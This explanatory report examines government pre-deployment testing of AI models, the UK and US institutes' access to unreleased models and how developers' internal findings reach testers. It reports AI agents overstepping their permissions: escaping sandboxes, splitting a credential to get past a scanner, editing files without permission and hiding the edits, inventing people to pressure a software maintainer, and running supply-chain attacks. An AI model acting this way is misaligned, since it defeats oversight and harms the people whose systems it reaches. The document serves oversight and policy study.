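# Government Pre-Deployment Testing as a Channel for AI Developers' Internal Findings

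## From an internal finding to a public warning

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Britain and the United States each set up a government institute for such testing in late 2023, and the largest developers have since let those institutes examine some of their models before release. The testers measure, for example, how much a model helps with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and how easily a user can get around its refusals.

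By the time a government test begins, the developer already knows a good deal about its model. An internal finding is anything the developer has learned from training, its own tests or staff use that outsiders do not yet know. Most internal findings are mundane, but some, called warning signs, suggest that the model could cause serious harm or escape its developer's control. Government testers work more closely with developers than almost any other outsiders do, so a warning sign could plausibly leave the company through them. Whether it does depends first on when in the model's life the finding turns up and on what exactly the company gives the testers.

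### How a developer finds out

The earliest evidence comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts, so the developer collects a large record of behaviour before the model has any users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview covers this stage and later ones (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks). Anthropic's staff sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, used an older model to summarise them, and reviewed the results. They found that the new model tried to get round network restrictions to download data that would shorten its task in about 0.05% of training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. The finding worried them somewhat, but they could not tell whether the behaviour would carry over to real work.

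Developers test their models during training, using saved versions called checkpoints. At Anthropic, an automated audit, in which one AI system plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour, ran regularly during training. It imitated long sessions on networked computers poorly, so it gave little idea of how severe the problem could become. The company then added a new step. It kept the first usable version away from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, one of which replayed a week of real staff requests. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

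Internal use, by the developer's own staff and systems, began on 24 February 2026, and the worst behaviour appeared during this period. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs that other users were running. Another version posted an internal user's technical material on a public web page against that user's intent. A third found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic later conceded that it had not known the level of risk when it began using the model, and that its 24-hour check had missed the most concerning behaviours.

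The last source is incident logs, which can show how often a behaviour occurs. Anthropic used an automated system to review stored staff sessions and found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%.

OpenAI went through much the same sequence with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited staff use that existing tests had not captured. During one internal evaluation, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results to a public code repository. In another case, a security scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so it split the credential in two, disguised the halves and reassembled them when the program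 ran. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring and restored limited access. It published the account on 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access and about two months after publicly announcing the same model's success in mathematics.

In "pre-deployment testing", "deployment" means release, but a developer may already be using the model internally by then. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Outside groups, including government organisations, received the model for testing before release. Anthropic's engineers were already running it on company systems, which is deployment in any ordinary sense. A government test timed to a release can therefore easily begin after staff have seen the behaviour that matters most. A developer may also decide not to release a model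 to the public, which leaves no general release date for scheduling the test.

Britain's AI Security Institute saw early on that a single test before release leaves gaps. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name, says a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals throughout a model's life, including the point in training when it overtakes the best existing systems.

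### Discovering a behaviour and handing over a finding

A tester can learn about a dangerous behaviour by running the model and observing it, or the developer can share what its staff already know, such as the training review, the incident logs or an engineer's account of an incident. Only the second route transmits an internal finding, although people often describe both as the testers "finding" the problem. A tester who only runs the model may reproduce the developer's finding, or may miss it and never learn that it existed.

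Some behaviours are common enough for a tester to find by chance. If a model tries to bypass network restrictions in 0.05% of episodes, a tester who runs 10,000 comparable episodes should see about five attempts. The outside partners who tested an early version of Mythos Preview reported that it was good at escaping from badly configured sandboxes, though it found no new way out of a well-configured one with modern patches. They had independently found something close to what Anthropic had seen in training.

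Concealment is much rarer. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool. At that rate, a tester with 10,000 sessions would have at most about a 1% chance of seeing one. This estimate is rough, because testers build scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rate could be higher where the chance to hide something is more obvious. It still helps explain why a small trial with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents of this type. Anthropic also saw no clear cover-ups in the final version, so a tester who received only that version could have run it for months without learning what earlier versions had done.

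The testing schedule adds to the difficulty. The AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme with three tiers, in which a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. The first tier consists of light automated tests and takes one to two weeks, including the report. The standard tier involves more manual work and takes another one to two weeks, and the elevated tier can take several weeks. If the automated tests miss a behaviour, nothing triggers the deeper tests, but a single incident log from the developer could lead the testers straight to that behaviour.

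The weakness of a handover is that the developer chooses what to include and how to describe it. The institute lists independent verification of companies' claims as one of the main reasons for outside testing, and a tester who only reads what the company supplies verifies very little. It is surely more useful to give testers both the logs, so they know where to look, and the model, so they can check the logs against it.

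An exercise by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, came close to that. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do and how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR is not a government body and the exercise was a pilot, but it shows that developers can pass internal findings to outsiders when they agree to.

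### The government bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has over 100 technical staff, and it tests models both before and after release. Its work has included systems that act on their own in ways that might limit human oversight, the kind of behaviour that appeared in internal use at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its early access to models rests on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. That access came into doubt in autumn 2026 after the White House reportedly asked two developers to hold new models back.

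The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission centred on competitiveness and foreign threats, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* recounts. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That name fits an executive order of late September which, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". This report uses "CAISI", the older and better-known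 name, for all periods.

CAISI also works through voluntary agreements with developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or absent safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a released model will do. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention loss of control over a model, so a developer whose incident log is full of cases of models evading permissions would find no obvious category for them. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its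 British counterpart receives, according to figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In the institutes' early days, the UK and US governments agreed to test models jointly and to share research insights and access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In principle, a finding that reached one government could therefore reach the other.

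The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Office demand information and evaluate models, and it requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Developers don't need the Office's approval to release a model, and it is unclear whether the Office has tested any model before release.

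Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and Australia have institutes of their own, but it is unclear whether any of them regularly tests models before release.

### Four questions about a warning sign

Four questions help establish how far a warning sign got beyond the developer. Did the government testers have access to the model, and to the version that misbehaved? Did they learn of the finding, either from the developer or through their own testing? Could they act on it by advising the developer, alerting another agency or delaying the release? Did the public learn of it?

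In an invented case, a developer's logs show that while staff were using a new model, it restarted four jobs that engineers had stopped, each time through a colleague's account. Three weeks before the planned release, the developer gives a government institute the same checkpoint with its safeguards off. The safety team also sends the institute the four session logs. The institute's testers reproduce the behaviour in two other settings, advise the developer to restrict which accounts the model can use, and brief the national cyber security agency. The developer adds a monitor and delays the release by ten days.

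However, their agreement keeps the logs and test results confidential. The system card says that a government partner tested the model's autonomy and that the results informed its safeguards. A hospital's IT manager reads that line and gives the model standing access to her servers. A rival developer, halfway through training a similar model, does not know to look for restarted jobs. The channel worked for the first three questions, but the public does not know about the four incidents.

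For some purposes, sharing a finding confidentially is enough. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in common software. Publishing the details of such flaws early would help attackers, and the people who most need them are those who can repair the software. A government can also prepare its own defences without telling anyone. Fixing one developer's safeguards involves even fewer people. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government says that findings inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, and that companies strengthen their safeguards as a result.

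Other purposes require a wider audience. Anthropic urged outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause damage that is hard to reverse, but such advice protects only the people who hear it. OpenAI published partly because it expected other developers to encounter the same problems with long-running models. Legislators also need to know about incidents to weigh a rule against them, and independent researchers need to know about them to check a developer's explanation.

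CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and ABC News reported that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this arrangement could lead to findings being altered or muted in deference to the industry. Supporters reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. While the results stay confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found nothing in a model or found something and did not disclose it.

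## The UK institute's voluntary access and its interruption in 2026

Developers voluntarily give the UK AI Security Institute access to unreleased models. No British law requires them to hand over a model or leave time for tests, and the institute cannot order anyone to delay a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026, a White House request to two American companies put the whole arrangement in doubt.

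### From Bletchley to the memoranda

The arrangement goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute. Leading developers agreed there that governments should help test their next models, including before release. The commitment was political, with no penalty for companies that ignored it, and press reports in 2024 described developers as slow to honour it. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed an agreement on joint testing, which the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described as following through on the summit's commitments. The agreement gave neither country's institute a right to obtain a model from a company.

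The institute's access has improved since 2024. Google DeepMind has worked with it since November 2023 to test the company's most capable models, according to Isaac and Larter (2025) in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, though they do not say how often the tests came before release. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. It is unclear who decides which models count as "core", though under a voluntary system it is presumably the companies. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to offer its Mythos model to the public, the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access, a sign of trust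 that the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, counts among Britain's assets in AI diplomacy.

During 2025 the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, signed a memorandum with each of the three developers. All three documents are public and short, and they mostly cover other subjects, such as AI tools for public services, computing infrastructure and scientific research.

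The institute appears in one sentence of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the technology secretary at the time signed on 13 February. The department and Anthropic are to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together to reduce those risks. The memorandum does not commit Anthropic to providing a model before release.

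The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published in July, has a section on exchanging technical information, under which the collaboration "may include" a larger partnership with the institute and "a new technical information sharing programme". Such a programme would be a natural route for internal findings, since it concerns what the company knows as well as what its model does under test. But the wording "may include" does not commit OpenAI to anything, and the memorandum does not specify what kind of information the programme would carry.

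Google DeepMind offered the most. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December and valid for 36 months, the company is to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also agreed to exchange more technical information on what frontier models can do, signs that progress is speeding up, economic effects and "emerging security risks". A warning sign from staff use would fit under the last heading, but the company decides what to include there. The text does not specify whom the institute has priority over or how long before release its access begins.

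All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None has a clause on the confidentiality of test results or on who may publish them. The Google DeepMind memorandum has rules on shared data, but they concern privacy law and personal information.

A separate research memorandum, which the institute and Google DeepMind announced on the same day, covers publication. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes joint publications and shared access to data and ideas. Isaac and Larter, writing for the company, also list access to proprietary models. The planned research includes ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and AI's effects on the economy. Joint papers suit that kind of work but are a poor way to report bad news about one company's unreleased product, because both partners normally have to agree before a joint paper appears.

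The terms that matter most to a warning sign are not public:

- how long before release the institute receives a model, and which checkpoints it receives
- whether the developer must share its own test results, training reviews or incident logs
- whether the developer may review, delay or block what the institute publishes
- whether the institute may pass a finding to another agency or another government without the developer's consent

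Such terms could still exist elsewhere, because each memorandum is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning that it does not override any contract between the same parties. Few companies would give outsiders an unreleased product without a confidentiality agreement, so contracts of this kind probably exist, but the public can only guess at their contents. A reader can't tell from the three memoranda whether Anthropic could veto a publication.

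### What the testers receive

Testers want a model's safeguards off when they measure the most it can do, and on when they measure how well the safeguards hold. The institute has tested both ways. In cyber tests in late July 2026, it gave agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and disabled the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, according to eWeek. Its red team, the staff who attack a model's defences, leaves the safeguards on. The team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

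Some of this work goes well beyond what an outsider could do with a customer account. In autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reported on joint work with the British and American institutes to strengthen the companies' safeguards. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers had provided "deep system access" for this work. They volunteered that access because they wanted the weaknesses found, but a developer has less reason to be so open about an incident that embarrasses it.

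None of the published memoranda guarantees a minimum testing time, though the deepest tests in the institute's own scheme can take several weeks. A developer that hands over a model ten days before release has in effect ruled out those tests. Six hours is well within any plausible test window, but finding a behaviour that appears once in many thousands of long sessions could take much longer. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told the New York Times that she is kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that must respond to it.

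The institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained and created, according to the same report. This is a serious gap if testing is meant to bring a developer's internal warning signs to light. Anthropic's earliest evidence of trouble with Mythos Preview came from its review of training transcripts. A tester without information about training would not know to ask about that review. The tester might still see the behaviour by running the model, but would not learn when it began, what reward had encouraged it or what the developer had already tried.

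The public memoranda also don't mention models that a company uses only internally. Read broadly, the term "frontier models" in Google DeepMind's clause could include them. But a developer could read the clause narrowly and wait until it had a release date before giving access, without breaking any published term, even if its engineers had been using the model for months.

The Star reports that the institute publishes research but shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies. It can therefore act on a finding by advising the developer or warning the security services, but it has no regulatory power to do more.

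### September and October 2026

The interruption began with Claude Mythos 5.1, whose predecessor the institute had tested in April. Anthropic had announced the new model earlier in September but had not given it to the institute. The company gave the institute no explanation, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report published in Business Standard. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and promised to work with the US government to widen access, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible.

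The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships let it test a range of models representing the industry's main jumps in capability. His argument has some merit. If several companies reach similar capabilities at about the same time, testing one company's model gives a rough idea of what the others can do. But testing one company's model is much less useful for finding warning signs in another's. The incidents in Anthropic's logs came from particular versions of a particular model, and no test of GPT-6 Astra would reveal them.

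On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met President Trump in New York during the United Nations General Assembly. Burnham proposed during the trip that the institute take a leading role in AI safety and regulation, and called for one set of global principles and standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

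Two days later, on Thursday 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person with knowledge of the matter. According to the Greek version of the article in enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, Politico described the companies as facing an awkward choice between withholding models from a well-resourced tester and displeasing the White House.

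On Friday 25 September a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the American reasons. The senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to review new models first and make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

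British officials played the matter down. In a statement, the government said the institute was continuing to work closely with the US government and both companies. It argued that the risks cross national borders and that no country can tackle them alone.

Anthropic certainly withheld Mythos 5.1, but it is less clear whether the models launched on 22 September were also withheld. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) treats Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the models at issue, and counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Politico's report, as other outlets relayed it, names only Mythos 5.1 as a model that Anthropic had actually withheld. If the institute did miss the three September models, it could no longer test them before deployment, because they were already on the market when the story broke.

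The American security argument is a serious one, because a model that finds unknown flaws in common software endangers anyone who has not yet repaired that software, and a government that gets the model first can repair its own. The official's claim of a standing policy is also consistent with the institute's earlier access to Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, if American testers had seen those models before British testers did. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that the US government already asks developers, under a voluntary framework, to give it access to the most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, the request may largely have repeated that existing arrangement.

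A place in the queue is of little use, however, if the developer releases the model as soon as the first tester has finished. Waiting for the American review and then allowing the institute its two lighter rounds of tests would add two to four weeks to a developer's schedule. Few developers would volunteer for that delay when companies launch rival models on the same day. The request was also hard to reconcile with the two governments' promises to each other. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom includes a pledge to advance the partnership between CAISI and the institute, partly by improving their understanding of the most advanced models.

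The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its September request. American developers could again give the institute early access without running afoul of the administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the American side gave no public reason for the reversal at the time. The restored access also covers Google DeepMind, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Press accounts of the September request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google DeepMind would have had reason to worry because, despite its London roots, the company that signed the British memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

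Narayan confirmed the news in a speech in London on Monday 12 October. The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the agreement, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III where ministers and technology executives talked. When Bloomberg asked how long the agreement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

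The interruption lasted longer than the usual figure of 17 days for at least one model, Mythos 5.1, which belonged to the line in which Anthropic had found some of its most worrying behaviour. The 17 days are the time between the two newspaper reports, from 24 September to 11 October. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and a parliamentary committee already knew by then that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Narayan's assurance was about the future and left open whether the institute had received the model by the time he spoke.

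### Would a law have helped?

Calls for legislation on testing predate the September request. The debate intensified in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke out of several cyber tests and reached real systems. Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, telling Parliament in July that it could eventually form part of the government's approach. Sunak, who set up the voluntary system, told the New York Times that companies can't be left to mark their own homework. That reasoning supports mandatory testing, because a company that can refuse outside testing is close to assessing itself.

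In the autumn, Britain lost access without any company breaking a legally enforceable promise, and regained it through lobbying. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that companies set the terms of access case by case for each outside group, while governments try to regain some control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted.

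Defenders of the voluntary system reply that compulsion would do more harm than good, because the most useful things developers now give the institute are ones they don't have to provide. If a law required every developer to provide a model four weeks before selling it in Britain, a reluctant company could comply by sending the finished version with all its safeguards on, a login and a 20-page manual, and routing every question through its lawyers. The testers would lose the versions without filters, the quick exchanges with engineers and perhaps the occasional private warning.

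There is some evidence for this view. The British institute received Mythos early without a statute behind it, while the EU's AI Office, which has one, did not. But the institute also had a head start, generous funding and staff from the leading companies and the intelligence services, and a statute would take none of that away. Companies also benefit from the testing because the red team finds weaknesses that they then fix, so they would have reason to keep cooperating beyond the legal minimum. I know of no case in which a testing law has caused a government to lose access it already had. It is plausible that one would, but that remains a guess.

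A stronger objection to a law is that it would not have prevented what happened in September. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so a British law that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. A law that tried to cover models with no British customers would be very hard to enforce against a company in San Francisco. A British law also could not have overridden a US order. Bloomberg reported that the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If it had used a similar power to block the institute's access in September, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments.

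For models on general sale, such as Opus 5.5, a law would have had more effect. A developer that wanted British customers would have had to wait for the American review and then allow the British tests, or launch in Britain later than elsewhere. That would give Britain leverage, though the delay would also hurt British customers. A law would work best against a developer that is merely slow or reluctant, which was the complaint in 2024, so the slow start after Bletchley is a better argument for compulsion than the events of autumn 2026. When the obstacle is the White House, Britain needs something to bargain with, and a new law aimed at American companies could well have made Narayan's lobbying harder.

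Other proposals would make Britain less dependent on American goodwill without changing the law. Narayan planned to argue in his October speech that the country should develop more technology itself to gain a greater say in how AI develops, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Carnegie Endowment sees British AI companies as something to offer the United States and China in return for their capabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's AI testing market and to research neglected security problems. These measures might make the institute more resilient, but even a thriving British testing industry would learn about an incident inside OpenAI only if OpenAI disclosed it.

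If Parliament did legislate, much would depend on the drafting. eWeek asks whether a legal test would cover only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access, the form in which models caused trouble in the summer. A duty tied to release would begin too late to catch what staff see during internal use. Most importantly for warning signs, a duty to hand over a model would not by itself require the developer to share what it already knows about it. Several proposals for deeper access, covered later, try to address this, but the British debate has mostly been about access to the model.

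In mid-November 2026, five weeks after the reversal, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described an institute with no legal power to compel anyone, and the government had not committed to mandatory testing. The nearest legislative step was Narayan's plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches, according to the Telegraph's account in Butcher. The duty would fall on companies that run critical national infrastructure, so an electricity company would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its systems. A developer whose own logs had recorded the same behaviour months earlier could still choose whether to tell the institute.

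## What the UK institute has published

The terms of the UK institute's access are mostly secret, so its public reports are the best guide to how much its testers can tell outsiders. The institute, which calls itself AISI in its reports, used colours in place of model names in its first results. It named two models in late 2024 but published little about individual models for most of 2025. In 2026 it named models in one report after another, sometimes with findings that were awkward for their developers.

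### From colours to names

The institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to a progress report on AISI's list of posts. Its first published results, dated 20 May 2024, instead came from tests run in April on models that were already public, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. In the same report, the institute's chair said his team had earlier tested a frontier model before deployment and promised to share more about such testing "in due course", but he did not name the model or give any results.

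Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* summarises the May results for five models, which the institute called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Several models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several solved hacking exercises meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones, and two could complete short software tasks on their own. Basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals, worked on all five, and some models produced harmful answers even when nobody was trying hard to get them. Because the institute identified the models only by colour, customers could learn not to rely on the built-in refusals of any of the five, but not which one was easiest to break.

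Outsiders also did not know whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, wrote that she didn't think it had tested GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. She was right that this exercise did not include GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May, after the tests.

The institute's first reports on named models were joint pre-deployment evaluations with CAISI. The two bodies published one on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. They tested both models before release but published the reports afterwards, 28 days after Anthropic released its model on 22 October and 13 days after OpenAI released o1 on 5 December.

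For more than eleven months after the o1 report, no title or summary on the institute's list gives results for a named model that the institute had tested before release. Its other work in that period included a benchmark for models that copy themselves and research on monitoring AI agents. In September 2025 it posted an account of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on their safeguards. OpenAI had published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the day before. That account gives examples such as joint attacks on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, but a company that picks the examples will naturally favor flaws it has already fixed.

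On 26 November 2025 the institute reported on alignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released the finished model two days earlier.

The Frontier AI Trends Report followed on 18 December 2025. It pooled results from two years of testing on more than 30 models, so it is much more useful for tracking the whole field than for judging any one product. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Over successive model generations, the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier. The institute presented the findings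 as data for decision-makers and avoided recommending policies.

Some of the Trends Report's findings were soon out of date. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The report had also found signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had behaved harmfully of its own accord. The institute's testers saw spontaneous harmful behaviour about seven months later.

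### The July runs

The institute's first report of 2026 on a named model, published in April, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. Soon afterwards the institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the result suggested that recent gains in cyber capability were not confined to one family of models. In July the institute published results for three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and, jointly with CAISI, Kimi K3. Naming these models is easier because testers need no permission to examine them.

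The next report came from an accident in late July, while the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an AI agent must reach a target, such as protected data. The institute ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. In the worst sequence, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several people and used them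 to press the project's maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused, and when others challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. These figures are not reliable rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

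The institute accepted some of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how they could use the internet. The institute conceded that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to revisit that decision. It had reason to revisit it because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it had published a post reporting cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

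The institute also could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test. This uncertainty affects how to interpret the deception, though the maintainer was real in either case.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the last run. The institute named both developers and gave the number of actions for each model. This is the fastest publication in the record, but the circumstances were unusual. The institute was reporting its own mistake, and the agent had acted publicly on GitHub, which hosted the project. The institute had to tell GitHub and other affected parties anyway, so the incident would have been hard to keep quiet. It also wanted other evaluators to learn from the incident,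 and on 23 October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

The institute built an evaluation based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source software, and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the company released the model on 3 September. If those cases included the institute's own July runs, as seems likely, it designed and ran the test within about five weeks.

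The institute tested whether Astra would leave the authorised part of a cybersecurity exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will install. Astra received a difficult challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every action it took, so this time it could not reach any real systems.

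In the results published on 28 September, Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities and used some of them to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified a problem. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

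The percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on the models' skill as well as their willingness, and a weaker model might start an attack and fail. Skill alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, because the institute also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than its predecessors. The institute's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result.

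Much of this was already public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day, has a section on the institute's findings, including the fake identities and the malicious code. It gives a count of 60 out of 499 samples (12%). The count fell to 2 out of 500 when the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. Gooding reported the outside findings in her launch coverage, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

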